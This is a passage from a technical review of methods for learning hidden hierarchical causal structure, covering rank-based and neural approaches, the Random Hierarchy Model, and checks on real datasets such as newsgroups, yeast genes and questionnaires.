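*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies data of the form $x=g(d,c)$, where $d$ is a list of discrete concepts, such as the shape of a dog's ears, and $c$ contains continuous attributes, such as lighting and angle. Higher-level discrete concepts, such as breed, may explain why the concepts in $d$ depend on each other.

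The function $g$ must be invertible. For fixed $d$, $g$ and its inverse must also be continuous, and $c$ must range over a closed, connected set. Each combination of concepts then produces one connected piece of the data space, and different pieces don't overlap. Suppose $c$ runs from 0 to 1 and a binary concept adds 2 when it is present. The data then fall between 0 and 1 when the concept is absent and between 2 and 3 when it is present, so each value determines whether the concept is present. If the concept added only 0.5, a value of 0.7 could occur with or without it, and $g$ would not be invertible.

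Kong and colleagues prove that all models satisfying these conditions divide the data in the same way. Splitting one piece between two states would divide a connected set into two separate closed parts, which is impossible. Joining two pieces under one state would require data in the gap between them.

This step identifies the combined state of all the concepts in $d$. The distributions of individual observed variables are then used to separate the concepts. For example, suppose there are two binary concepts and $X_1$ depends only on the first. Then $X_1$ has only two distinct distributions across the four combined states, and states that share a distribution have the same value of the first concept. The general version uses a theorem by Kivva and colleagues, which requires that no concept's observed children be a subset of another's.

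For the higher levels, the method again uses ranks, now of joint probability tables. If a hidden variable with $K$ states separates two groups of discrete variables, their table is a sum of $K$ products of non-negative numbers. The non-negative rank is the smallest number of such products needed to reproduce the table. Kong and colleagues prove that, apart from coincidences among the parameters, this rank equals the smallest number of joint states of any set of variables that trek-separates the groups. Two binary separators therefore give a rank of four, whereas two separators in a linear model give a rank of two.

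Ordinary rank can be too low. The table

$$\frac18\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has rank three, but a single hidden variable needs four states to produce it. Non-negative rank is expensive to compute, so the algorithm uses ordinary rank as a substitute. It then applies the search procedure of RLCD, treating each state of a hidden variable as a separate variable and merging the states afterwards. As with linear rank methods, some arrows remain undirected and some levels may merge. The method also excludes triangles of three mutually connected variables if any of them is a hidden higher-level concept, and it becomes slow when variables have many states.

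On nine simulated hierarchies with continuous data, the method had F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.98. The earlier method by Kivva and colleagues, which does not model higher-level hidden variables, scored between 0.63 and 0.69. On seven hierarchies with only discrete variables, the scores were 0.73 to 1.0, compared with 0 to 0.63 for RLCD with its linear rank test. The continuous data came from mixtures of Gaussians, which always overlap slightly and so violate the invertibility condition, but the high scores suggest that a small overlap does little harm.

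Kong and colleagues also propose that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn such a hierarchy, with the noisiest steps corresponding to the highest-level concepts. In one example, adding "dog" to the text prompt worked only at the first step, while adding "wide eyes" still worked at step 5. But a dog also takes up more of the picture than its eyes, so the order may reflect size as much as abstraction. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not guarantee that diffusion models recover the true concepts.

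### Predictions that pass through a bottleneck

*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) returns to continuous hidden variables but no longer requires them to be functions of the data. It considers $E[y\mid x]$, the best prediction of one group of observed variables, $y$, from another group, $x$. The Jacobian of this prediction is the table of derivatives of each predicted variable with respect to each variable in $x$. In a linear Gaussian model, the Jacobian has the same rank as the table of covariances between $x$ and $y$.

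Suppose $d$ hidden variables $z$ separate the groups, and that $d$ numbers $g(x)$ summarize everything $x$ reveals about $z$. Then

$$E[y\mid x]=\int E[y\mid z]\,p(z\mid g(x))\,dz=f(g(x)),\qquad J=J_f\,J_g.$$

The prediction depends on $x$ only through $d$ numbers. $J_f$ has $d$ columns and $J_g$ has $d$ rows, so the rank of $J$ is at most $d$. Prashant and colleagues show that the rank equals the size of the smallest separating set, except at special parameter values.

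The existence of such a summary is a strong assumption. In the cube example with Gaussian noise, no single continuous function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ keeps all the information about $h$ in $X_1$ and $X_2$. The assumption is unnecessary if the links from $z$ to $y$ are linear, since $E[y\mid x]$ is then a linear function of $E[z\mid x]$.

The method also requires each hidden variable to have at least two pure children and to be the same number of edges from all the observed variables below it. A topic therefore can't have both words and subtopics as children. Under these conditions, a variable can have several parents, and the ranks determine the whole graph except for the names of the hidden variables.

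Prashant and colleagues use the ranks to prove that the graph is identifiable, but their algorithm doesn't calculate them. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes data into hidden values and learns to reconstruct the data from them. The decoder follows the structural equations of the hierarchy, with a switch $M_{ik}$ for each possible edge from $i$ to $k$. During training, the switches take random values between zero and one, and gradient descent adjusts their probabilities together with the other parameters. Penalties discourage unnecessary edges, dependent noise terms and hidden variables with too few pure children. The number of pure children of $i$ is

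$$\sum_k M_{ik}\prod_{j\ne i}(1-M_{jk}),$$

because each term is one only if $k$ is a child of $i$ and of no other variable. The algorithm can also switch off all the edges from a hidden variable, so it learns how many hidden variables to use.

Learning the graph this way requires only one network, whereas the method of Kong, Huang and colleagues trains many in sequence and can pass errors up the hierarchy. But gradient descent may stop at a poor solution, so Prashant and colleagues run it from ten random starting points and keep the result with the lowest loss. On ten random graphs with 7 to 13 variables, their method had an average F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.68 for the 2023 method of Kong and colleagues and 0.65 for the linear rank method of Huang and colleagues. Prashant and colleagues do not state how many samples these runs used. In a separate test, their method scored at least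 0.95 on each of four fixed graphs, even though two of them used links with a sharp corner, which violate the smoothness condition.

### Second derivatives of the log-density

*Hessian Rank Constraint* (2026) replaces the covariance table with a table of mixed second derivatives of the log-density,

$$H_{AB}=\frac{\partial^2\log p(a,b)}{\partial a\,\partial b^\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two groups of observed variables. For linear Gaussian data, this table is constant and has the same rank as the covariance table, so a single separating variable implies the usual tetrad constraint.

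To see how the rank relates to the hidden variables, suppose $d$ hidden variables $Z$ separate the groups, and let $s_A(a,z)=\nabla_a\log p(a\mid z)$ and $s_B(b,z)=\nabla_b\log p(b\mid z)$. Differentiating $p(a,b)=\int p(a\mid z)\,p(b\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$ gives

$$\nabla_a\log p(a,b)=E[s_A(a,Z)\mid a,b].$$

Now differentiate with respect to $b$. The function $s_A$ doesn't contain $b$, so only the posterior distribution of $Z$, its distribution given the data, changes. The derivative of the log posterior with respect to $b$ is $s_B$ minus its posterior average, so

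$$H_{AB}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(s_A(a,Z),\,s_B(b,Z)\mid a,b\big).$$

The paper then assumes that both functions are affine in $z$, meaning that each is a constant plus a linear term once the observed values are fixed: $s_A=u_A(a)+V_A(a)z$, and likewise for $B$. The constants drop out of the covariance, which leaves

$$H_{AB}=V_A(a)\,\operatorname{Cov}(Z\mid a,b)\,V_B(b)^\top.$$

The middle matrix is $d\times d$, so the rank is at most $d$. For the smallest separating set, the rank equals $d$ if the data leave some uncertainty in every direction of $Z$ and each group depends on every direction. If two hidden variables affect one group only through their sum, the rank is one.

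The affine assumption allows some curved links. If $X=e^{h+\varepsilon}$ with standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the derivative of $\log p(x\mid h)$ with respect to $x$ is $(h-\log x-1)/x$, which is affine in $h$. Taking logarithms would make this model linear, so covariance rank would also work on the transformed data. With the Hessian, however, the analyst doesn't need to know which transformation to use.

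If the noise is added after the curve, as in $X=f(h)+\varepsilon$, the derivative is $(f(h)-x)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is affine in $h$ only if $f$ is a straight line. In the cube example, $H_{AB}$ therefore contains the posterior covariances of $h$ and $h^3$, up to a constant factor, and has rank two, like the ordinary covariance table. The Jacobian of Prashant and colleagues has the same form here, except that its posterior depends on only one group.

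Over a small range of $h$, $h^3$ is nearly linear in $h$. Without any data on $h$, the two correlate at 0.77. If the posterior of $h$ is Gaussian with mean 1, the correlation is 0.81 at a variance of 0.5, 0.96 at 0.05, and 0.995 at 0.005. A correlation of one would give a rank of exactly one, so the method comes closest to the right count when the measurements are precise.

The paper bounds the error for such cases. If the posterior of $Z$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of some point, the true matrix differs from the affine version by at most

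$$\tfrac12\,\delta^3\big(\|V_A\|\,\|C_B\|+\|V_B\|\,\|C_A\|\big)+\tfrac14\,\delta^4\,\|C_A\|\,\|C_B\|,$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ measure how strongly $s_A$ and $s_B$ curve as $z$ changes. Halving $\delta$ divides the first term by eight, whereas the matrix itself shrinks only by about four. With Gaussian noise, the posterior has no strict limits unless the hidden variable does, so in many models the bound is only a guide.

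### Estimating the Hessian

The method estimates the unknown density by placing a smooth bump at every data point and adding the bumps, then differentiates the sum. Second derivatives are hard to estimate this way. With two variables in each group and the best bump width, the paper's error bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/6}$. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples with two variables in each group and 128 times as many with three, compared with four times as many to halve the error in a covariance.

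Estimation error makes every singular value positive, so the method needs a threshold to estimate the rank. It resamples the data with replacement, recomputes the matrix each time and records the size of the change. The threshold is a high quantile of these changes or a fixed fraction of the largest singular value, whichever is greater. The method counts the singular values above the threshold at several points where data are plentiful and takes the most common count as the rank. The paper proves that a threshold gives the right rank if it exceeds the estimation error and is less than half the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix, but it does not prove that resampling finds such a threshold.

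The rank condition applies to any separating set, but the paper's algorithm covers only models in which each observed variable has one hidden parent. The algorithm forms clusters by checking that all three ways of splitting four variables into pairs give rank one, then tests for conditional independence among the hidden variables as the linear methods do. Like LGES, it therefore doesn't cover hidden variables whose children are all hidden. The paper also cites a generalized tetrad constraint (Ying et al., 2025) for testing conditional independence given a single hidden variable in nonlinear models.

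The simulations used nonlinear measurements but linear links among the hidden variables, with sample sizes between 200 and 9,000. The table gives F1 scores for the graph of hidden variables, averaged over ten graphs of each size and ten runs per graph.

| Hidden variables | Hessian rank | Prashant and colleagues | Kong and colleagues (2023 method) | Linear tetrad method of Silva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
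| 4 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The comparison favours the Hessian method because the data have the clusters it assumes. Each hidden variable has its own measurements, so a hidden variable with an edge to another is at different distances from its observed descendants, which violates the layering condition of Prashant and colleagues. Independent noise in every measurement violates the main assumption of the 2023 method.

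The measurements were also precise. With four hidden variables and 3,000 samples, the Hessian method scored 0.96 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, 0.85 at 0.5 and 0.54 at 1. Because the simulations multiplied each curve by a factor between 2 and 5 before adding noise, a measurement from a sine curve that covers its full range evenly has a correlation of at least 0.82 with its noise-free value, even at the highest noise level. That is higher than the correlations on two of the four leaf edges in the running example. A wider range of hidden values also reduced accuracy, since it makes a curve depart further from a straight line.

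## Neural networks that recover a hidden hierarchy

The methods described so far are all designed to find hidden variables. Most neural networks instead learn to predict missing pieces of their data, such as the next word of a text. Hidden variables would help with that, because much of a long passage affects the next word only through its topic. A network trained only to predict might therefore learn to represent them. To test this, researchers need data whose hidden tree they already know.

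### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) provides data with a hidden hierarchy through the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language. Each string comes from a tree with $L$ levels of hidden variables above the visible tokens. Each variable takes one of $v$ symbols, and each level has its own set of symbols. Each hidden symbol has $m$ equally likely production rules, and each rule replaces it with a specific ordered group of $s$ symbols from the level below. To generate a string, one draws the root symbol at random, then applies a randomly chosen rule to it and to each resulting hidden symbol until only the $p=s^L$ tokens remain.

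The rules are chosen at random and then fixed for all strings, and no two symbols can produce the same group, so each group has only one possible parent. Of the $v^s$ possible groups, $vm$ are grammatical, a fraction $f=m/v^{s-1}$. If $f=1$, all strings are equally likely, and the strings alone carry no information about the rules.

The model has several predecessors. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), Mossel brought models from evolutionary biology to deep learning theory in 2016, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2018 that repeated clustering can learn these models. DeGiuli added random production rules in 2019.

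### Groups that predict the same context

In a small case with $L=2$, $s=2$, $v=3$ and $m=2$, the tokens are a, b and c, and the hidden symbols above them are α, β and γ. The root produces αα, αβ, ββ, βγ, γγ or γα, each with probability 1/6. The table lists the rules for the hidden symbols and the distribution of the third token given the first two.

| Parent of the first pair | First pair | Third token is a | b | c |
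|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | ab or cc | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| β | ba or ac | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| γ | bb or ca | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The pairs "ab" and "cc" share no tokens, but they predict the same third token because they affect the rest of the string only through α. A learner that sees only strings can therefore sort the six pairs into three clusters and treat each cluster as a hidden symbol. Korchinski and colleagues call groups "synonyms" if they have the same parent.

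A single token is less informative. A first token of "a" could belong to "ab" or "ac", so the probabilities for the third token are averages of the first two rows: 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. Each rule the learner has not learned adds more of this averaging, which is why distant tokens are only weakly correlated.

### The cost of each level

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated how quickly the signal fades. If the nearest common ancestor of two tokens is $\ell$ levels up, the square of their typical covariance is about $(1-f)/(v^3m^{2\ell-1})$. The squared sampling error is about $1/(v^2N)$, so the covariance becomes detectable at around

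$$N_\ell=\frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}$$

samples. Going up one level adds a rule to the path on each side, which multiplies the number of samples by $m^2$. For strings of eight tokens with $s=2$, $v=32$ and $m=8$, the three thresholds are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million. Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the last token of such strings. The error fell in steps at roughly these sample sizes.

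A learner needs fewer samples if, once it has recovered the lower hidden variables throughout the string, it uses them as context in place of the tokens. Then only the path down to the predicted token gets longer with each level, so each level multiplies the number of samples needed by $m$ instead of $m^2$. Recovering every level below the root this way takes about $vm^{L+1}$ samples.

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, improved faster than transformers predicting the last token. When they let the filters differ between positions, the later steps of improvement slowed to the transformers' rate. This suggests that convolutional networks improve faster because they learn a rule in one place and apply it everywhere.

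Korchinski and colleagues also shorten the other side of the path, by predicting hidden variables from hidden variables. The path then always contains three rules: the one that produced the group, the one that produced the target, and the one that produced the parents of both. This takes about $vm^3$ samples at every level. The table gives the counts for $v=m=8$, without constant factors.

| What the learner predicts | Samples | $L=3$ | $L=6$ |
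|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, from tokens | $vm^{2L-1}$ | 262,144 | 69 billion |
| Tokens, from hidden variables | $vm^{L+1}$ | 32,768 | 16.8 million |
| Hidden variables, from hidden variables | $vm^3$ | 4,096 | 4,096 |

These values require $s$ to be at least 3, because with $s=2$ every pair would be grammatical. With $s=3$, the strings have 27 tokens at $L=3$ and 729 at $L=6$. The middle row grows exponentially with depth, but only as about $p^{1.9}$ in the string length $p$.

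Each further level takes more data to learn, which also affects what a network can generate. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, found that diffusion models needed about $m^{\ell+1}$ samples to obey the rules at level $\ell$. With a moderate amount of data, the models produced strings that were correct locally but didn't fit together as a whole.

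### Hidden symbols inside a network

Falling error doesn't prove that a network represents the hidden symbols, so Cagnetta and Wyart tested this by either replacing a hidden symbol in the strings or keeping it and switching to another of its rules. A representation of the symbol should change in the first case but not in the second. In convolutional networks with four hidden levels, the representations began to behave this way at about the predicted sample sizes. These networks had the same branching as the tree, but Cagnetta and colleagues later saw the same pattern in transformers, which don't have that branching built in.

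Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, studied where a trained transformer stores each symbol. Their strings had 32 tokens and five hidden levels. They used regression to measure how strongly the network's activity at each position reflected each of the tree's 63 variables. After the first layer, the activity at the second token encoded the parent of the first two tokens. After the second layer, the activity at the fourth token encoded the grandparent of the first four. Higher up, the match between layers and tree levels was less exact, and the third layer already partly encoded a variable expected only in the fourth.

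So a network trained only to predict tokens can find the hidden tree, at least in this artificial language. Evidence from natural text is less direct because nobody knows the true tree. In five open language models, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that features in deeper layers tended to stay active over longer stretches of text. That fits a hierarchy in which higher variables govern longer passages, but it doesn't show that the features are nested.

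### Iterative latent clustering

To prove that the smaller sample count is achievable, Korchinski and colleagues use an algorithm called iterative latent clustering:

1. Divide the string into consecutive groups of $s$ tokens.
2. For each distinct group, record how often each symbol appears at a chosen position in a neighbouring group with the same grandparent. These frequencies form the group's context vector.
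3. Sort the context vectors into $v$ clusters.
4. Replace each group with the label of its cluster, and repeat with the shorter string.

The algorithm stops below the root. In the small example, the six top-level pairs are equally common and there is nothing outside them to predict, so there is no way to tell from the data which pairs share a root symbol.

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm recovers every hidden level below the root, along with its rules, with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

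$$N\ge C\left(vm+\frac{vm^3}{1-f}\right)\log\frac{Lvm}{\delta}.$$

The recovered symbols may have different names from the originals. $C$ does not depend on $v$, $m$ or $L$. With $v=m=8$ and $\delta=0.05$, going from three levels to six raises this bound by 8%, compared with a factor of 512 for token-level prediction.

The first term in the brackets ensures that every group appears often enough. The second ensures that the error in each group's context vector is smaller than the distance between the true context vectors of different parents. Each of the $vm$ groups appears about $N/(vm)$ times, so the error is about $\sqrt{vm/N}$. The distance is about $\sqrt{1-f}/m$, so the error is smaller once $N$ exceeds about $vm^3/(1-f)$.

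Errors don't build up from level to level as they can in recursive grouping. If the clusters at one level are right, their labels are exactly the hidden symbols, so the next level starts with error-free data. The bound grows more slowly than the $\log p$ minimum for finding an unknown tree, since $L$ is proportional to $\log p$. That minimum doesn't apply here because the algorithm is given the tree's shape, and all positions at one level follow the same rules.

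The theorem assumes that all grammatical groups are about equally common, that the context vectors of different parents are far enough apart, and that the clustering method tolerates small errors. Korchinski and colleagues support the second assumption by calculating the typical size of the signal, but they do not prove that every pair of parents in a random grammar is well separated.

In simulations of the algorithm using k-means clustering, with $L=5$, $s=3$, $v=8$ and varying $m$, the number of samples needed for 50% accuracy grew as $m^{3.1\pm0.3}$, close to the predicted exponent of 3.

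### Networks that predict their own representations

The same paper turns the algorithm into a neural network with one module per level. Each module has a predictor, which estimates the neighbouring symbols of a group, and a clusterer, which gives groups with similar predictions the same label. The labels become the input to the next module. The network isn't given $v$, and it has enough labels to give every group its own, so it has to learn to group synonyms together.

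With $L=4$, $s=3$ and $v=10$, the required number of samples grew as about $m^{2.9}$. In another test, with $v=16$ and $m=8$, the required number did not change noticeably between three levels and seven. This is the most direct evidence that adding levels barely increases the number of samples needed. However, the group size, the number of levels and which groups share a grandparent are built into the network's design, so it learns the hidden symbols and their rules but not the shape of the tree.

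A network that generates its own targets can also succeed at its task by making them trivial. Korchinski and colleagues usually prevent this with a teacher, a copy of the network that supplies the targets and whose weights lag behind the original's. When they removed the teacher but still let the clustering objective adjust the predictor, the predictions became uninformative, because predictions like that are easy to cluster. Training the predictor and the clustering part separately solved the problem without a teacher.

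Data2vec, an existing training method for speech, images and text, comes closer to finding the tree on its own. A student network receives an input with some positions hidden and learns to predict the representations that a teacher network produces at those positions from the whole input. Neither network contains modules for the levels of a tree. Korchinski and colleagues trained a data2vec transformer on strings of 16 tokens with $L=4$, $s=2$ and $v=16$, hiding 15% of the positions. They then trained a small classifier on labelled examples to identify the root symbol from the network's representations.

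The number of samples needed grew as about $m^{2.8}$. When the same transformer learned to predict the hidden tokens themselves, the number grew as $m^5$, as the token-level theory predicts for four levels. Data2vec also gave synonyms similar representations at all three levels below the root.

Korchinski and colleagues explain this as an implicit form of iterative clustering. At first, the teacher's representations contain little more than the tokens, so the student learns the lowest hidden symbols. As the teacher's weights catch up to the student's, those symbols become part of the targets, and the student can learn the next level from them. The explanation assumes that the targets contain the learned symbols in a simple form, which a separate test supports, and that training picks up any detectable correlation. It is not a proof. These runs all had four levels, so they support the claim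 about depth only through the exponent of $m$.

### What the model leaves out

The hidden symbols in the Random Hierarchy Model are unusually easy to infer because, once the rules are known, the tokens determine every symbol below the root with certainty. In the running example, the leaves give only a noisy estimate of $h$. A token can occur under several symbols, as "a" does above, so the model allows for words with two meanings. But each occurrence has only one parent, so "program" can't belong to two topics at once, though it can in a latent hierarchy.

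Random rules matter too, because they create the correlations the learner uses. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes rules chosen so that no single low-level symbol gives any information about its parent. With two symbols and rules that produce pairs, for example, one parent produces 00 or 11 and the other produces 01 or 10. Predicting the root then becomes the parity problem, even for a learner with labelled examples. Labels do help when the rules are random, and Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep network trained one layer at a time can then learn to predict the root from a number of samples that grows as about $m^L$.

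The largest simplification is the fixed shape of the tree. Recursive grouping and the other tree algorithms have to infer which leaves share a parent, but here the first $s$ tokens always do. In language, the grouping also changes from sentence to sentence. "The complex houses" could be a noun phrase, or "houses" could be the verb.

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars in which each symbol produces either two or three children, so the tree's shape varies and the learner doesn't know where a group begins or ends. Two adjacent tokens may be a complete pair, part of a group of three, or on opposite sides of a boundary. With a large vocabulary, true pairs have a much stronger average correlation with the root than accidental ones, so a learner can find the pairs first and then subtract their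 effect to find the triples.

If each symbol has $m_2$ rules for pairs and $m_3$ for triples, and uses a pair half the time, the predicted number of samples is about $8^{L-1}\,v\,m_3\,m_2^{L-1}$. In tests with two and three levels, the number of samples that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew with $v$ as predicted. Every training string came with its root label, and every token was the same number of levels below the root, so the result doesn't extend the depth-independent bound to unlabelled strings with unknown trees.

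Wu and Cai (2026), in *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, allow unlabelled data from a mixture of hidden trees whose shapes are unknown. They prove that a transformer trained to fill in masked tokens can closely match the distribution using a number of samples polynomial in the string length, the vocabulary size, and the numbers of hidden states and trees. But the proof assumes that training finds the best possible fit, and it guarantees only that the network matches the distribution. Since a star with enough hidden states can match a tree's distribution exactly, the network need not represent the tree.

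Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fit both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler, non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical grammar.

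## Performance on real data

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the hidden tree and can count the edges that a method gets wrong. With real data, the true tree is almost never known, because nobody measured the hidden variables. For example, no record exists of how many topics underlie a collection of newsgroup posts, or of whether "sport" is one variable or two.

Researchers therefore judge a learned hierarchy indirectly. They can test how well it predicts held-out data. They can compare its hidden nodes with information that wasn't used to learn it, such as a list of which proteins bind to which genes. They can also learn the hierarchy again with another method or sample and check whether the same nodes appear.

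Good predictions alone don't confirm the graph, since a star with enough hidden states can reproduce a tree's distribution. Dong and colleagues note that even in linear Gaussian models, different graphs can impose the same equations on the covariances, so observational data can't distinguish them without further assumptions. A sensible label for a hidden variable is also weak evidence if the person who chose it had already read the list of words.

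Evolutionary trees come closest to having a right answer, because the unobserved ancestors did exist and the species split in a particular order. Topics and industries have no comparable history. The inferred order can be partly checked against evidence from outside the alignment. Fossils show that some groups already existed at a certain date, and a second gene, inherited through the same ancestors, should give nearly the same tree. These checks are only partial because fossils are sparse and a gene's history can differ from that of the species carrying it.

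Matching a known graph can be hard even when every variable is measured. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied a standard search to recordings of ten drives by one car, with twelve channels such as steering angle and wheel speed. Basic vehicle dynamics gives nine expected edges, including one from the car's speed to the speed of each wheel. The search found one to six edges per drive, at most two of which were among the nine. On a straight drive, the speed channels correlate at 1.00, so nothing in the data distinguishes them.

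### Predicting unseen data

Choi and colleagues fitted their trees to the monthly share returns of 84 companies from 1990 to 2007, about 216 months of data. They compared methods by BIC, where scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Hidden variables | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Chow–Liu grouping with neighbor joining | 29 | −12,294 |
| Neighbor joining | 45 | −12,747 |
| Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping | 26 | −13,174 |
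| Chow–Liu tree | 0 | −13,547 |
| Recursive grouping | 12 | −14,300 |

The best tree has a log-likelihood 1,331 points above that of the Chow–Liu tree, and the penalty for its 29 extra parameters is only 78 points. Hidden variables help a great deal if they are in the right places. Recursive grouping added twelve hidden variables and did worse than a tree with none. A likely reason is that it works on all 84 companies at once and can't undo an early mistake. With 216 months of data, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.07, so early mistakes are likely.

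BIC scores a model on the months used to fit it. Choi and colleagues did not test the trees on later returns, so this comparison can't show whether the groupings would have held up in 2008.

Choi and colleagues compared models on newsgroup data that record which of 100 words appear in each of 16,242 posts. When they used all the posts, a star with a single 16-state hidden variable had the best BIC, −230,925. The best tree with several hidden variables, from neighbor joining, scored −232,257. They suspected that the star was overfitting, so they split the posts at random, refitted every model on one half and measured its log-likelihood on the other.

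| Method | Training half | Test half | Hidden variables, half the posts | Hidden variables, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor joining | −115,319 | −116,011 | 77 | 74 |
| Chow–Liu grouping with neighbor joining | −115,372 | −116,036 | 80 | 74 |
| Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping | −115,565 | −116,199 | 51 | 51 |
| Star | −112,746 | −116,884 | 1 | 1 |
| Regularized Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping | −116,980 | −117,652 | 27 | 26 |
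| Greedy binary tree of Harmeling and Williams | −117,172 | −117,957 | 78 | 98 |
| Regularized Chow–Liu grouping with neighbor joining | −117,723 | −118,606 | 34 | 27 |
| Recursive grouping | −118,280 | −119,181 | 8 | 30 |
| Chow–Liu tree | −119,013 | −120,107 | 0 | 0 |

The star's score fell by 4,138 points between the two halves, compared with about 700 for neighbor joining. According to its parameter count, the refitted star had 10 states instead of 16, and it no longer had the best BIC. On the test half, neighbor joining gave a typical post a probability about 11% higher than the star did and 66% higher than the Chow–Liu tree did. Neighbor joining and its Chow–Liu version practically tied, with a difference of 25 points, or 0.3% per post.

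This is good evidence that a tree of hidden variables describes word use better than a single set of clusters or a tree of words alone. It is weaker evidence for the particular topics that Choi and colleagues name. Those topics come from the regularized version of Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping, which predicted the test half worse than the overfitted star did. They favour that version because its small number of hidden variables makes it easier to interpret.

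### Topic labels and words with two meanings

Choi and colleagues interpret three hidden variables in their newsgroup tree as sports, computer technology and medicine. They chose these labels by reading the words under each variable, as Zhang and Poon did for their text model. The only support for the newsgroup labels is that they look sensible. Since each post came from a named newsgroup, a better check would have been to measure how often the "sports" variable was in its sports state for posts from the sports groups.

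The labels in the share-price tree are slightly easier to check. One hidden variable has all the retail stores as its children, which is some evidence for its label because a retailer elsewhere in the tree would have counted against it. Two other hidden variables group the commercial banks. Choi and colleagues did not compare their groups with a standard list of industries or calculate a score.

Some words, like "program" and "win", don't fit in one place. "Win" may refer to the Windows operating system or to winning a game. Suppose it correlates positively with both "disk" and "team", while "disk" and "team" correlate negatively because posts that mention a team rarely mention a disk. The product of the three correlations is then negative, which a latent tree can't produce if all its variables have two states, as they do here. A hidden variable with three states, for computers, sports and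 everything else, could produce it, but would merge the two topics into one node.

A tree of two-state variables has to misrepresent at least one of these relations. Placing "win" under sports understates its connection with computers. This method also allows observed variables inside the tree, so "win" can go between the two topics, but that would imply a positive correlation between sports words and computer words. In either case, someone reading the tree would have no warning that the position of "win" is a compromise.

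### Checking hidden nodes against outside records

Gene regulation is a stronger test. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, and experiments can establish which genes a factor binds to. A factor's activity is harder to measure, because a cell can activate a protein without making more of it. This makes activity a natural candidate for a hidden variable.

*Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* learned a tree from the activity of 1,035 yeast genes under normal conditions and stresses such as heat and starvation. The tree had 90 hidden variables. For each one, the researchers listed the genes that correlated strongly with it and compared the list with separate data on which genes each transcription factor binds to. If a factor binds to 50 of the 1,035 genes, a list of 64 genes should include about three of them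 by chance. A much larger overlap suggests that the hidden variable reflects the factor's activity.

Of the 90 hidden variables, 51 matched at least one factor at a threshold meant to keep false matches to about 5%. The matches included factors known to control the yeast's response to particular stresses, such as Hsf1 for heat shock and Gcn4 for amino acid starvation. The researchers compared their results with those of ARACNE, an established method that uses the activity of a factor's own gene as a proxy for the factor's activity. ARACNE recovered only a small subset of the important regulators.

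The binding data were not used to group the genes, so these matches are much better evidence than a plausible label. But they support the hidden variables more than the edges of the tree. One hidden variable, linked to the response to osmotic stress, has only three genes as direct neighbours, though 64 are listed as strongly correlated with it. The researchers explain that the tree constraint allows only some of a variable's correlated genes to be its neighbours. Genes with several regulators therefore pose the same problem as words with several meanings.

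The 51 matches involve only 28 factors, so some factors match several hidden variables. Some variables that matched no factor correspond to a broader process. For example, one variable's list is rich in genes that regulate the cell cycle, although the known cell-cycle factors don't appear to control those genes directly.

Questionnaires allow a similar comparison, because psychologists publish scoring keys that assign each item to the trait it is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues ran the rank-based method RLCD on five questionnaires without giving it the keys. They matched each hidden variable with the published scale that contained most of its items. Purity is the share of a hidden variable's items that belong to its matched scale, averaged over the hidden variables.

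| Questionnaire | Respondents | Published scales | Hidden variables found | Items under a hidden variable | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, anxiety and stress (DASS) | 5,000 | 3 | 9 | 40 of 42 | 0.86 |
| Personality (HEXACO) | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 64 of 240 | 0.80 |
| Mindfulness (KIMS) | 521 | 4 | 11 | 29 of 39 | 0.88 |
| Vocational interests (RIASEC) | 5,000 | 6 | 13 | 28 of 48 | 0.95 |
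| World Values Survey | 5,000 | 7 | 12 | 21 of 21 | 0.53 |

Small groups get fairly high purity by chance, because each is matched with whichever scale fits it best. Four items drawn at random from three scales of 14 items average a purity of 0.58, and two items drawn from six scales of eight average 0.57. The scores of 0.86 for DASS and 0.95 for RIASEC are well above these, so the method found groups that the psychologists had intended.

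However, it usually divided them more finely. Six of the nine hidden variables in DASS lie entirely within one published scale, and the other three mix anxiety with stress. One of the finer groups includes trembling and difficulty breathing, which are physical symptoms of anxiety. The finer groups may be real traits or may reflect similarly worded items, and the key can't show which.

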